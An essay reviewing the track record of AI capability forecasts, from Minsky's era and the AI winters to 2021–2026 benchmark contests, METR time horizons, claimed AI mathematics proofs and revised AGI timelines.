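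Minsky may never have made his best-known prediction. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted him as saying that "in from three to eight years" there would be "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being". Minsky denied saying this and wrote a long rebuttal. The article also got Alan Turing's first name wrong, calling him "Ronald". Bert Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with the *Life* reporter, said that many of the article's quotations were imaginary or out of context.

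Minsky's own published forecasts were less extreme, though still too optimistic. In 1961, he wrote that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within his generation's lifetime (he was 33, and he died in 2016). In 1967, he was convinced that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. If a generation is 25 or 30 years, he expected this by the 1990s.

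The mathematician I. J. Good pushed back his forecast for advanced machine intelligence. In 1962, he guessed that machines would take over the hardest scientific problems by 1978, which was 16 years away. By 1970, he guessed that a machine far surpassing any human would arrive in about 1994, give or take ten years, which was 24 years away.

Their colleagues were more cautious. Muehlhauser reports a 1972 survey, published by Donald Michie, of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field. About 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50 years. Most of them expected it by 2022, which was too early, but only about a quarter came close to the optimism of the famous quotations. Muehlhauser knows of no other such survey until 2005, and he notes that the vast majority of early AI publications gave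 no timetable. Researchers who expected slow progress may have had less reason to write about it.

### Lighthill and the first AI winter

Disappointment set in well before the founders' deadlines. In 1966, a US advisory committee found no prospect of useful machine translation of scientific texts any time soon, and the government cancelled its funding for the subject. In 1973, the British mathematician James Lighthill reviewed AI for Britain's Science Research Council and concluded that no part of it had made the major impact its researchers had promised. A central problem was combinatorial explosion, in which the number of possibilities a program has to search multiplies with every step. A method that solves a small test problem can therefore be impractical for real ones.

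The British government decided, based on Lighthill's report, to end support for AI research at all but two universities. DARPA, the US military's research agency, cut its AI funding at about the same time. Historians often call the following years the first "AI winter", although they disagree about how severe it was. One of them, Nils Nilsson, describes the years from about 1975 to 1985 as boom times.

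Lighthill was right about the methods of his day, and researchers largely agreed by the mid-1970s. The British government restored the funding in the 1980s, when expert systems began to make money. These programs apply rules taken from human specialists. One configured computer orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation and was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year by 1986.

Muehlhauser found little sign that the boom revived the old predictions. A later search turned up only three published individual forecasts of human-level AI from 1971 to 1992, all extrapolations of computing power. The phrase "AI winter" comes from a 1984 panel where senior researchers warned colleagues against raising expectations too high. For about fifteen years, some AI researchers promised human-level machines within a few years, but most of the field then became careful. It is therefore unfair to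 say that researchers have always made such promises.

### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

Judging whether the famous predictions were typical requires a wider sample. For the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with advanced AI, Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter searched the literature and found 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analysed the 95 that gave a timeline for human-level AI.

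Stuart Armstrong reduced each of the 95 forecasts to a single year. He used the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range, the year given a 50% likelihood if there was one, and the median answer for a group of experts. A survey of 67 scientists therefore counts as one forecast, the same as one person's guess.

The predicted dates varied widely, and gaps of fifty years between forecasts were common. There was some clustering, though, with 34 of the 95 predictions (36%) putting human-level AI 16 to 25 years after the forecast. This gives some support to the old joke that AI is always twenty years away. Another theory, that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from dying, fit the data poorly. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy in 55 cases, and in only 12 of those did the predicted date fall within five years of it.

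They also mistakenly reported that experts' dates looked just like those of non-experts, and many writers have repeated this. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that the public database had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column that recorded how each forecaster arrived at a date, in which "expert authority" meant roughly an appeal to expert intuition without further argument. Several people, including Good and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, were counted as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala both accept the correction.

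Differences appeared when Armstrong sorted the forecasts again, this time into four groups. The share of forecasts that put AGI 10 to 25 years ahead was 54% among people working specifically on AGI, 47% among futurists, 27% among other AI researchers and 13% among everyone else. Half of the dates in that last group were more than 75 years away. The data are sparse, but the people most committed to building AGI seem to have expected it soonest. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* suggests two reasons to expect a bias towards early dates: optimists are more likely to become experts, and optimistic predictions are more likely to get published.

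Armstrong and Sotala also compared the fifteen forecasts whose dates had already passed with the rest, and found that they had looked much the same when people made them. This similarity is weaker evidence against the remaining forecasts than it seems. Human-level AI had not arrived by 2012, so every forecast that had come due had failed, and there were no successful ones to compare. Even if forecasters always answer "twenty years", that answer can eventually be right. If AGI arrives in 2032, the people who gave it in 2012 will have been correct.

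The 95 forecasts also contain much less information than 95 independent forecasts would. Muehlhauser examined 65 forecasts from the same collection, all made by individuals, and found that 46 came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and a single series of interviews from 2011 and 2012. The collectors had social ties to the second and third sources, so people with other contacts might have found forecasts with quite different dates.

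### Chess, Go and self-driving cars

Other forecasts underestimated progress in AI. The standard example is the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, whose 1965 report *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* was the most substantial early attack on the field. Dreyfus wrote that no chess program could yet play even at amateur level, and in 1967 he lost a game to Mac Hack, a program from MIT. The story is often retold as if he had said that computers would *never* play decent chess.

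But Dreyfus's remark about amateur play described the programs of 1965. Muehlhauser expected the report to be weak but concluded that its criticisms were largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. Dreyfus was careless with words, and often wrote that a "digital computer" could not do something when he meant a computer that followed hand-written rules for manipulating symbols. Taken literally, his claims ruled out systems that learn from data, as today's models do. The report was still one of the better forecasts of its time if we judge it by what he seems to have meant.

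Go is a clearer case of underestimation. It has far more possible positions than chess, so the search methods that won at chess did not work well. After Deep Blue's victory in 1997, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told *The New York Times* that it might take a hundred years for a computer to beat humans at Go. In 2014, Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the strongest Go programs, guessed about ten years in an interview with *Wired*. Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in March 2016, about eight years earlier than Coulom had guessed. Feng-hsiung Hsu, who had helped to build Deep Blue, was more accurate about the timing. He predicted in 2007 that a machine could reach champion level within ten years, though he expected it to win by brute-force search rather than with neural networks.

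In *The AI people have been right a lot*, the journalist Dylan Matthews recalls a similar misjudgement. He once thought that several people were making a bad bet by devoting their careers to AI. One of them, Chris Olah, went on to co-found Anthropic, and Matthews now thinks he was badly wrong. His story also shows the selection problem that Lerch and colleagues describe, because writers seldom tell the stories of people who bet their careers on a technology that failed.

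Forecasters again set dates too early for self-driving cars. Kurzweil expected them by 2010 and then expected them everywhere by 2019, according to the programmer Dan Luu, who graded several futurists' predictions. In April 2019, Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020, but it ended that year with none. Google's sister company Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in October 2020, but only in part of the Phoenix area. It has since expanded to other American cities.

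So the cars were possible, but the forecasters were wrong about how quickly a convincing demonstration would lead to a car reliable enough to use everywhere. A 1982 *Fortune* article that Muehlhauser quotes had already called this mistake the "first-step fallacy", in which people see a simple program work and take it for the beginning of a useful thinking machine. Go didn't have this problem, because a program that can win in the laboratory can win anywhere else.

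### Is AI unusual?

Forecasters of other technologies have also tended to be wrong, but it is hard to say how often. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) found many past long-range forecasts too imprecise to judge.

For *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky (2022) wanted forecasters who had not become famous for being right, so he chose the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He asked the firm Arb Research to score the predictions in their non-fiction. Arb collected about a third of that non-fiction and graded the predictions made at least thirty years ahead. It also rated their difficulty, counting a prediction as difficult if it went beyond the trends of its time or was unusually detailed. The table leaves out ambiguous cases.

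| Writer | Correct | Incorrect | Share correct | Share correct, difficult predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 44% | 48% (10 of 21) |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 47% | 58% (14 of 24) |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 32% | 6% (1 of 17) |

In 1964, Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars and that people would read documents on the screens of their phones. He also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Karnofsky considers Asimov impressive, Clarke solid and Heinlein poor, and he thinks the overall record is good enough to justify taking long-range forecasts seriously, though he admits there is no benchmark for what counts as good. The scoring is also debatable. Heinlein wrote in 1949 that space travel would come much sooner than in fifty years, and Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth in 1961. But after Karnofsky posted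 the essay on the forum LessWrong, a reader objected that Arb had marked Heinlein's prediction wrong.

Luu is much harsher. He started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and graded their predictions as written. Of those he could score, Patrick Dixon did best, with 10% right, while the physicist Michio Kaku got 3%. Kurzweil got 7% on a list of predictions for which his admirers claim 86%. Since both figures cover the same list, the gap has to come from the grading. Luu objects that Karnofsky's more generous view of Kurzweil depends on counting "weakly true" predictions as successes.

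The most accurate people in Luu's essay were not professional futurists. The programmer Steve Yegge got about half of his predictions right, mostly because he knew the software business well, but even he expected change slightly too soon. The economist Bryan Caplan had won all 23 of his bets. But he mostly bets against other people's strong claims, and Luu notes that this method cannot predict a big change until it is already very likely. A perfect record from this method would therefore tell us little about whether AI will transform the world.

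Neither review reports how many of the wrong predictions were too early and how many too late. But Luu's general complaint is that futurists predicted many revolutionary changes and only a few happened. *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* also describes technology forecasts as mostly far too optimistic, with wireless telephony and computers as exceptions. Early AI forecasters were therefore not very unusual in being too optimistic, although the arrival of human-level AI was especially hard to predict because nobody knew how to build it.

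### Amara's law

Many technologists would answer with Amara's law, named after Roy Amara, who for many years headed the Institute for the Future, a Californian think tank. According to Futility Closet's *Amara's Law* (2026), he said in 1978: "We tend to overestimate the effect of a technology in the short run" and to underestimate it in the long run. Ridley, in *We overestimate the impact of innovation in the short term but…*, says that it is unclear when Amara first said it, and that colleagues remember him making the point in the 1960s or 1970s. The computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider was already quoting a similar maxim in 1965. Digitopoly's *Amara's Law* (2026) attributes these errors to excited people forgetting the mundane obstacles that slow a technology down at first and failing to see how its consequences compound over decades.

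Both explanations are plausible, but nobody seems to have tested Amara's law directly. A test would need short-range and long-range forecasts about the same technologies. For the law to hold, the short-range forecasts would have to be too high and the long-range ones too low. Amara also didn't say when the short run ends, so anyone can defend the law against a disappointing technology by saying the long run hasn't arrived yet.

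Kurzweil's record is the nearest thing to a test of the law, and it is evidence against it. Karnofsky reports that volunteers graded the predictions Kurzweil made in 1999 for 2009 and 2019. For 2009, about as many were true or weakly true as were false or weakly false. For 2019, the false ones outnumbered the true ones by almost three to one, and Karnofsky calls Kurzweil "too aggressive overall". But Kurzweil is a single forecaster, and he assumed exponential growth almost everywhere, so he was very unlikely to overlook compounding. The 1972 survey does not fit the law either, because even the scientists who expected human-level AI to take 20 to 50 years were too optimistic.

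Reviews of published predictions make people look more prone to overestimation than they are, because reviewers can grade only the predictions that somebody made. If nobody in 1970 thought of some later use of computers, the omission appears on no list of failed forecasts, even though it is the kind of long-run underestimate Amara had in mind. Amara's claim that people overestimate technology in the short run has decent support, but his claim that they underestimate it in the long run rests mostly on examples such as the computer.

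In 1963 Claude Shannon, one of the four people who proposed the Dartmouth workshop, wrote that prophecies are usually "far too conservative", because people extrapolate in a straight line while technology grows exponentially. This was a shrewd point about computers in general but badly timed as a guide to AI forecasts, since Simon's chess deadline passed unmet in 1967 and the AI winter began in 1973.

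### How much this matters for present forecasts

Karnofsky thinks present forecasts of transformative AI deserve more trust than the old ones because the novelists made casual guesses, while recent forecasters have surveyed hundreds of AI researchers, trained themselves in calibration and spent thousands of hours on their reports. Many of those reports came from Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky was helping to run. Luu replies that some of this work uses the failed futurists' methods and merely adds probabilities at the end.

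The accuracy of a forecast probably depends on what the forecaster is extrapolating. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested six rules for predicting the cost of 62 technologies by applying each rule to past data and comparing its predictions with what happened next. The best was Wright's law, under which costs fall by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. Moore's law, in the general form where costs fall exponentially over time, was nearly as good. Today's forecasters have data series to extend that Simon and Minsky lacked, and Sarma and colleagues think that trends in computing power and investment are informative about the near future.

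A trend in computing power does not by itself show when AGI will arrive. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish progress that comes from "grind", meaning steady work and money, from progress that needs new insights, whose timing is very hard to predict. They would accept an extrapolation to human-level AI only from someone who has shown that grind is enough. According to a history that Muehlhauser quotes, many of AI's founders believed that understanding great chess would mean understanding the core of human thought. Deep Blue showed that they were wrong, since it could play chess and do nothing else. Inferring general intelligence from rising benchmark scores is similar, though safer, because current models can do many things besides pass tests.

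The change of method also limits what we can learn from the early failures. AI's founders relied mostly on hand-written rules and search, which broke down outside simplified problems. Today's systems learn from data and have so far improved as developers gave them more computing power, so the reason for the old failures no longer applies. Today's methods may still have a flaw that nobody has noticed yet, just as few people in 1960 noticed the flaw in rules and search.

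By the end of this period, forecasts had become formal enough to score. In 2019, Open Philanthropy commissioned questions about AI progress from the forecasting site Metaculus. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* cites a July 2021 review of 64 resolved AI questions, which found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters tended to expect faster progress than occurred. So there was no sign yet of a general tendency to underestimate AI, even though AlphaGo had surprised many people a few years earlier.

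Most of the forecasting errors before 1975 came from one shared belief, that the methods of the day would scale up to real problems, so they amount to little more than one independent mistake. This justifies a wide range around any date for AGI, but not adding a fixed number of years to every modern forecast. It also means that a case for systematic underestimation has to rest on what has happened since 2020.

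## Forecasts of AI capabilities since 2021

Since 2021, several organisers have run contests and surveys about AI that come much closer to a fair test than the predictions of the early decades. Most of the forecasts scored so far were too low, with the largest errors in mathematics. Some forecasts for 2025 were nearly exact, and a few were too high.

### Steinhardt's contests

In 2021, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of the best scores AI would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. He used the forecasting platform Hypermind, with a $5,000 prize pool for each question (*AI forecasting two years in*, 2023). One benchmark, MATH, consists of contest problems without answer choices. Another, MMLU, consists of multiple-choice questions on school, university and professional subjects. The other two tested how well AI recognises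 what happens in videos and classifies images that someone has altered to fool it.

When the forecasts were made, the best system scored about 7% on MATH, and the forecasters expected 52% by 2025. Steinhardt found this surprisingly bold and was not sure his own range would have included 50%. By the first closing date, in June 2022, a Google model had scored 50.3%, reaching in one year roughly the level the forecasters had expected after four.

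Their distributions were also too narrow, since the results lay far out in the upper tails. Hypermind's software may have contributed. In a comment on Steinhardt's first review, *AI forecasting one year in*, a participant explained that the software limited how widely people could spread their probabilities. The participant thought a wider spread might have covered the MMLU result, but was 90% sure that the MATH result would still have been above the 95th percentile. Progress on the altered images was slower than the forecasters expected.

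Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for MATH and MMLU in July 2022. A year later, the MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th, so his median forecast was slightly too high for MATH and slightly too low for MMLU. Two questions are too few to show that he had become calibrated, but one large surprise seems to have been enough to correct his expectations for these two benchmarks.

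### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Other forecasters did not adjust as well. The 169 superforecasters and domain experts in the 2022 tournament still underestimated progress, even though the tournament ran from June to October and most of the forecasting took place after Google's result on MATH. The table gives the Forecasting Research Institute's figures for the probabilities that the two groups assigned to what happened. QuALITY tests the comprehension of long texts, and the International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest for secondary-school students.

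| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave the AI outcomes two and a half times the probability that the superforecasters did, though neither group thought them likely. All four results came from language models, and two concerned mathematics, so they were not four independent surprises.

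Forecasts about climate technology, by contrast, were too optimistic. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 10,000 tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 32 times as much and the experts 60 times as much.

These people were therefore not sceptical of technology in general. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. The experts' better record on AI may come less from knowing the subject than from being more ready to expect change.

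On the 38 questions with known answers, the individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other assuming that the current trend would continue. The institute explains that many questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of all the forecasts was considerably more accurate than the individual forecasts, but it did not clearly beat the trend rule.

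One of the questions due in 2030 is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then affirm that AGI exists. The superforecasters put the chance at 1% and the experts at 9%.

### What AI researchers expected

Since 2016, AI Impacts has been surveying people who publish at the leading machine-learning conferences. Their median forecast for when machines will outperform people at every task was 2061 in the first survey and 2060 in 2022, then moved to 2047 in 2023. Some of the surveys' forecasts about narrower tasks can already be checked. In 2016 the respondents expected AI to write good high-school essays by 2026, and chatbots could do so about three years earlier. They also expected a machine to be able to drive a truck by 2027, a date that has not yet arrived.

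The December 2024 survey of over 1,000 researchers produced the most striking error. According to Todd, their median date for AI to solve an unsolved mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems was about 2054. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose these seven problems in 2000 and offers a million dollars for solving each. AI systems produced the first claimed solutions in 2026.

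A survey about the end of 2025 shows that forecasts from around the same time could also be accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the survey's median forecasts with the results. The starting scores in the table include o3's, an OpenAI model that had recently raised several of them.

| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
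| RE-Bench (AI research engineering) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

The result was above the median forecast on four of the five benchmarks, though only barely on two of them. Even if the questions were independent, at least four results would land above the median by chance about 19% of the time. The forecasters missed badly only on Cybench, and they were too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified. This is a good record compared with Steinhardt's first contest or the 2022 tournament, and these forecasters expected large gains within a year.

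### Todd's scorecard

Todd's review of October 2026 is the broadest comparison of groups. Much of it draws on LEAP, a panel on which the Forecasting Research Institute regularly asks AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public about AI. Todd joined it in August 2025. These were his forecasts about capabilities:

| Question, for the end of 2026 | Todd's forecast | Other forecasters | What happened |
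|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 32% | Mostly lower | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score (competitive programming) | 23% | Well below 23% on average | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success | 6 hours (range about 5 to 9) | Mostly 3 hours | 3 hours reached in April 2026 |

In Todd's assessment, superforecasters and the general public made the least accurate forecasts. AI experts did better but also expected slower progress than occurred. Only the leaders of AI companies tended to expect faster progress than occurred, and Todd thinks a reader who took their "six months" to mean six to eighteen months would have done well.

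Todd had also written an article in March 2025 that gave a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and many readers accused him of repeating company hype. Its main prediction, which has held so far, was that four sources of progress would keep working through 2028: larger initial training runs, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), more computing time per answer, and software that lets a model act as an agent. Of the figures he gave for the end of 2026, he counts about three as on track and three or four as having predicted progress that was too slow.

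Todd blames his errors on guessing halfway between the old and new trends and on thinking in percentage points. He says he had corrected both habits by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards.

The figures mostly match the original trackers. Epoch AI, which runs FrontierMath, also puts the best score at the end of 2025 at about 40%. But in June 2026 it published a corrected version of the benchmark after finding errors in 42% of the problems. Forecasts from August 2025 referred to the old problems, so they are not quite comparable with scores from September 2026. Todd's forecast was still too low, because the score at the end of 2025 had already passed what he predicted for a year later. He also says that AI was more than three years ahead of his forecast of 97% for 2030, although 94% is still slightly short of that.

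The time-horizon date is also approximate. METR evaluated the model that passed three hours, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, in March 2026 and added it to its public chart in May. Whichever date is used, the model passed three hours more than seven months before the panel's typical forecast.

A more general problem is that Todd scored these forecasts before their deadline. Scoring early can show that a forecast was too low, but not that it was too high. This probably distorts the results only slightly, because Todd reports both his misses and his successes, and nothing in the table looks likely to finish below the panel's expectations.

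Todd's FrontierMath forecast was also, oddly, lower than the survey median that Epoch AI reports for a date a year earlier. The two questions may have counted different results, such as a developer's own tests in one and independent tests in the other. If so, some of the apparent error comes from how the questions were worded.

The panel's long-range views remained cautious even after these surprises. In spring 2026, the experts' median date for AGI was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047, assuming it arrives before 2100. Their definition was demanding, since the AI had to outdo the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The Forecasting Research Institute itself thinks recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

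### How METR measures time horizons

METR's researchers collect tasks, mostly in software, and time skilled people as they complete them. They then have an AI system attempt the same tasks. Short tasks usually succeed and long ones usually fail, so the researchers fit a falling curve to the results:

chance of success on a task of length t = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵇ)

Here h is the task length at which the system succeeds half the time, called its 50% time horizon, and b describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the length at which the same curve falls to 0.8, where (t ÷ h)ᵇ equals one quarter. If b is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. METR's estimates for Claude Mythos Preview, at least 16 hours at 50% success and about 4 hours at 80%, have roughly this ratio.

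These hours are human working time, and the AI itself may finish a four-hour task in minutes.

METR warns that time horizon estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its present tasks, because too few of them are that long. The horizon is the task length at which a system succeeds half the time, so estimating it requires tasks on which the system often fails. If the system solves nearly every task, the fitted curve crosses 50% beyond the data, and the estimate depends heavily on the curve's assumed shape. If only five tasks were longer than 16 hours, for example, one more success among them would raise the success rate on those tasks by 20 points and could move the estimated horizon by many hours.

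This also means it may never be possible to say precisely how good Todd's forecast was. If the ratio stays at four, an 80% horizon of 6 hours corresponds to a 50% horizon of 24 hours, well outside the reliable range. The panel's forecast of 3 hours, however, was clearly too low.

The horizon also varies greatly with the type of task. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a forecaster at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research reports that the 50% horizon seemed to be about 20 times longer on software tasks whose results are easy to check than on METR's tasks. The forecaster admits to having wrongly expected it to be only about four times longer. On tasks drawn at random from the daily work of AI companies, the horizon seemed to be two or three times shorter than on METR's.

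The technologist Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks the gap in daily work is much larger. Using data that OpenAI and Google have published about their employees' use of AI, he finds a horizon at 80% success of about nine minutes at Google and, after some adjustments in the models' favour, about 16 minutes at OpenAI. Horizons estimated from the newest models' general capability scores are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. Naam points out that a computer can mark answers to METR's tasks as right or wrong, while real work is messier, and that an expert may need a tenth of the time METR assumes for a task.

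The OpenAI horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than forecasters had projected. Naam concludes that forecasts based on benchmarks *overestimate* what AI can do at work. His evidence has a weakness, because employees choose which tasks to give AI. If they give better models harder tasks, the success rate can stay flat while the models improve. Still, a gap this large is a good reason not to treat a long benchmark horizon as a measure of what AI can do in an office.

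### Mathematics, the largest surprise

Todd estimated a 7% chance that AI would solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize by December 2027. He had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and producing new insights. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted such progress, in July 2025. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called that forecast "pure fantasy".

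Benchmarks gave some warning, but not much. The best score on the hardest section of FrontierMath was about 5% when the section opened in July 2025. By September 2026, the best score was 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems, according to the technology outlet QbitAI.

The best-confirmed research result is the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the zeros of a function that encodes the prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked on the proof with the company's AI system Claude for about six weeks and released it on 20 November 2026. Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the release included no paper, only source code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every logical step.

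A proof that passes such a check can still be worthless if it proves the wrong statement or exploits a fault in the checker. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers dealt with both risks within a day. They confirmed that the theorem in the code was identical to the standard statement of the hypothesis, which experts had already vetted. Dozens of people compiled all 17 million lines. Several checking programs by different authors then accepted the proof, including two that have been formally proved never to accept a false proof.

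Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) adds that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the proof to 76,000 lines. There is little reason left to doubt the proof's validity. Alpöge doesn't yet understand all the arguments, however, and the Clay institute still requires a suitable publication, at least two years' wait and general acceptance among mathematicians before it will consider a prize.

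Alpöge steered the search, though he wrote in his note that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Mint, *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Even if his guidance means that AI did not solve the problem by itself, 2054 would be hard to defend as a good central estimate.

Other results from 2026 still lacked full independent validation in late November:

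- **Navier–Stokes.** On 8 September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented an AI-generated proof that the equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge then found that the Lean code does not match the written proof. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.
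- **A later Navier–Stokes claim.** Researchers announced a result about the equations in three dimensions on 20 November, and Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reported that nobody outside their team had checked it.
- **Kakeya and the Exponential Time Hypothesis.** On 26 October, OpenAI claimed a proof of the Kakeya conjecture, about the space needed to turn a needle, in any number of dimensions. It also claimed a disproof of a widely held assumption about how fast algorithms can be. It released the output for both, and experts were still examining it.
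- **Yang–Mills theory.** OpenAI also claimed to have proved that a theory central to particle physics is mathematically sound. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five outside physicists, whom OpenAI had convened, accepted the Lean code on 10 November. They do not claim to understand the 1,147-page written proof fully, and it remains unpublished.
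- **Hundreds of smaller results.** OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in October and warned that those without a Lean proof could contain errors.

The Yang–Mills claim also shows that people may disagree about what a proof achieves even if its code is valid. The Millennium problem has a second part, the "mass gap", which the proof doesn't address. Peter Woit of Columbia University objects in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the official problem statement explicitly rules out this weak kind of existence proof unless it comes with further results. The physicist Edward Witten, who helped write that statement, nevertheless calls the proof a "very important milestone".

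Mathematics may be an unusually favourable field for AI, because a computer can check a Lean proof however strange it is. The Redwood forecaster's largest error also concerned tasks that are easy to check. Much of the underestimation since 2021 may therefore come from the single mistake of underrating how quickly AI would improve at tasks where a computer can check the answers. That would be an important error, but it would not justify expecting equally large surprises in work that is hard to judge.

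### Forecasts that came out too high

The best-known forecast of fast progress is *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, AI takes over programming and then AI research during 2027, and superintelligence follows before the end of the year. The scenario was faster than its authors' median expectations, so it should not be scored as if they had given it even odds.

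An early self-assessment put progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace, averaged over many measures, but at only 17% for the speed-up that AI was giving to AI research. By August 2026 the self-assessed overall pace was 70–90%, so a year of events in the scenario took roughly 13 to 17 months. The scenario was too fast, but closer than most of the panel forecasts in Todd's scorecard. It was less accurate about real work, where Naam calculates that it overestimated the length of task AI can handle inside companies by more than a hundredfold.

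Company leaders have also set early dates. Anthropic predicted "powerful AI", roughly meaning systems more capable than Nobel Prize winners in most fields, by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for making a prediction at all, but criticizes it for being imprecise and lacking intermediate milestones, and considers it unlikely to come true. The prediction can't be scored until the date has passed, and may be hard to score even then because it has no precise test.

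The median Metaculus forecast for the first general AI system moved from about 2031 at the end of 2024 to October 2032 in July 2026, while benchmark scores were beating most forecasts. To meet the question's criteria, a system must, among other things, control a robot that can assemble a model car, so success in mathematics and programming is not enough. A separate question with an easier test, for "weakly general" AI, had a median forecast of August 2028 in July 2026.

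Forecasters who always think AGI is about seven years away will move their predicted date a year later every year, even if they learn nothing else. The Metaculus median moved later by somewhat more than a year in about a year and a half, which is close to that pattern. This suggests that these forecasters did not see the benchmark results as a reason to expect AGI sooner.

### Progress close to trend

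Marcus argues that recent progress has been near its existing trend, and Epoch AI's Capabilities Index gives this some support. The index's top score rose from 150 for OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. That is about 16 points a year, compared with the 14 or 15 points a year Epoch AI had measured since 2024.

This argument answers the claim that AI suddenly sped up in 2026. It does not show that forecasters had been right, because forecasts can be too low even when progress stays on trend, if forecasters expected the trend to fade. Todd says that he made this mistake, and the results of the 2022 tournament also favour trends over judgement. But the choice of trend matters. In early 2025 the slower trend went back many years, while the faster one had lasted only about a year, so it was reasonable to doubt that the faster one would continue.

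### The revisions of November 2026

On 5 November, METR published an estimate that AI development at Anthropic was moving about twice as fast as in previous years. Four METR researchers had spent eleven weeks at the company. They would not have been surprised by any speedup from 1.3 to 3 times, and they guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Several well-known forecasters changed their predicted dates within days.

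The AI Futures Project, whose members had already revised their dates in both directions, made the largest change. At the end of 2025, its leader Daniel Kokotajlo said that progress was "somewhat slower" than in *AI 2027* and gave a date around 2030, according to The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'*. By April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) had moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company with such a system would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to program.

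That forecast relied on METR's time horizons. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) listed the weaknesses of this method, chiefly that nobody knows which horizon would mean AI can replace programmers. The update added a method based on how much AI speeds up engineers' work, and its forecast dates became only slightly earlier.

In the November update, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast a more advanced milestone, the superhuman AI researcher. A company that had one would rather work with AI alone than with the best human researchers and no AI. All of the forecasters now expect it in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. Kokotajlo had previously given it an even chance of arriving before 2029, and Lifland's median had been about 2030.

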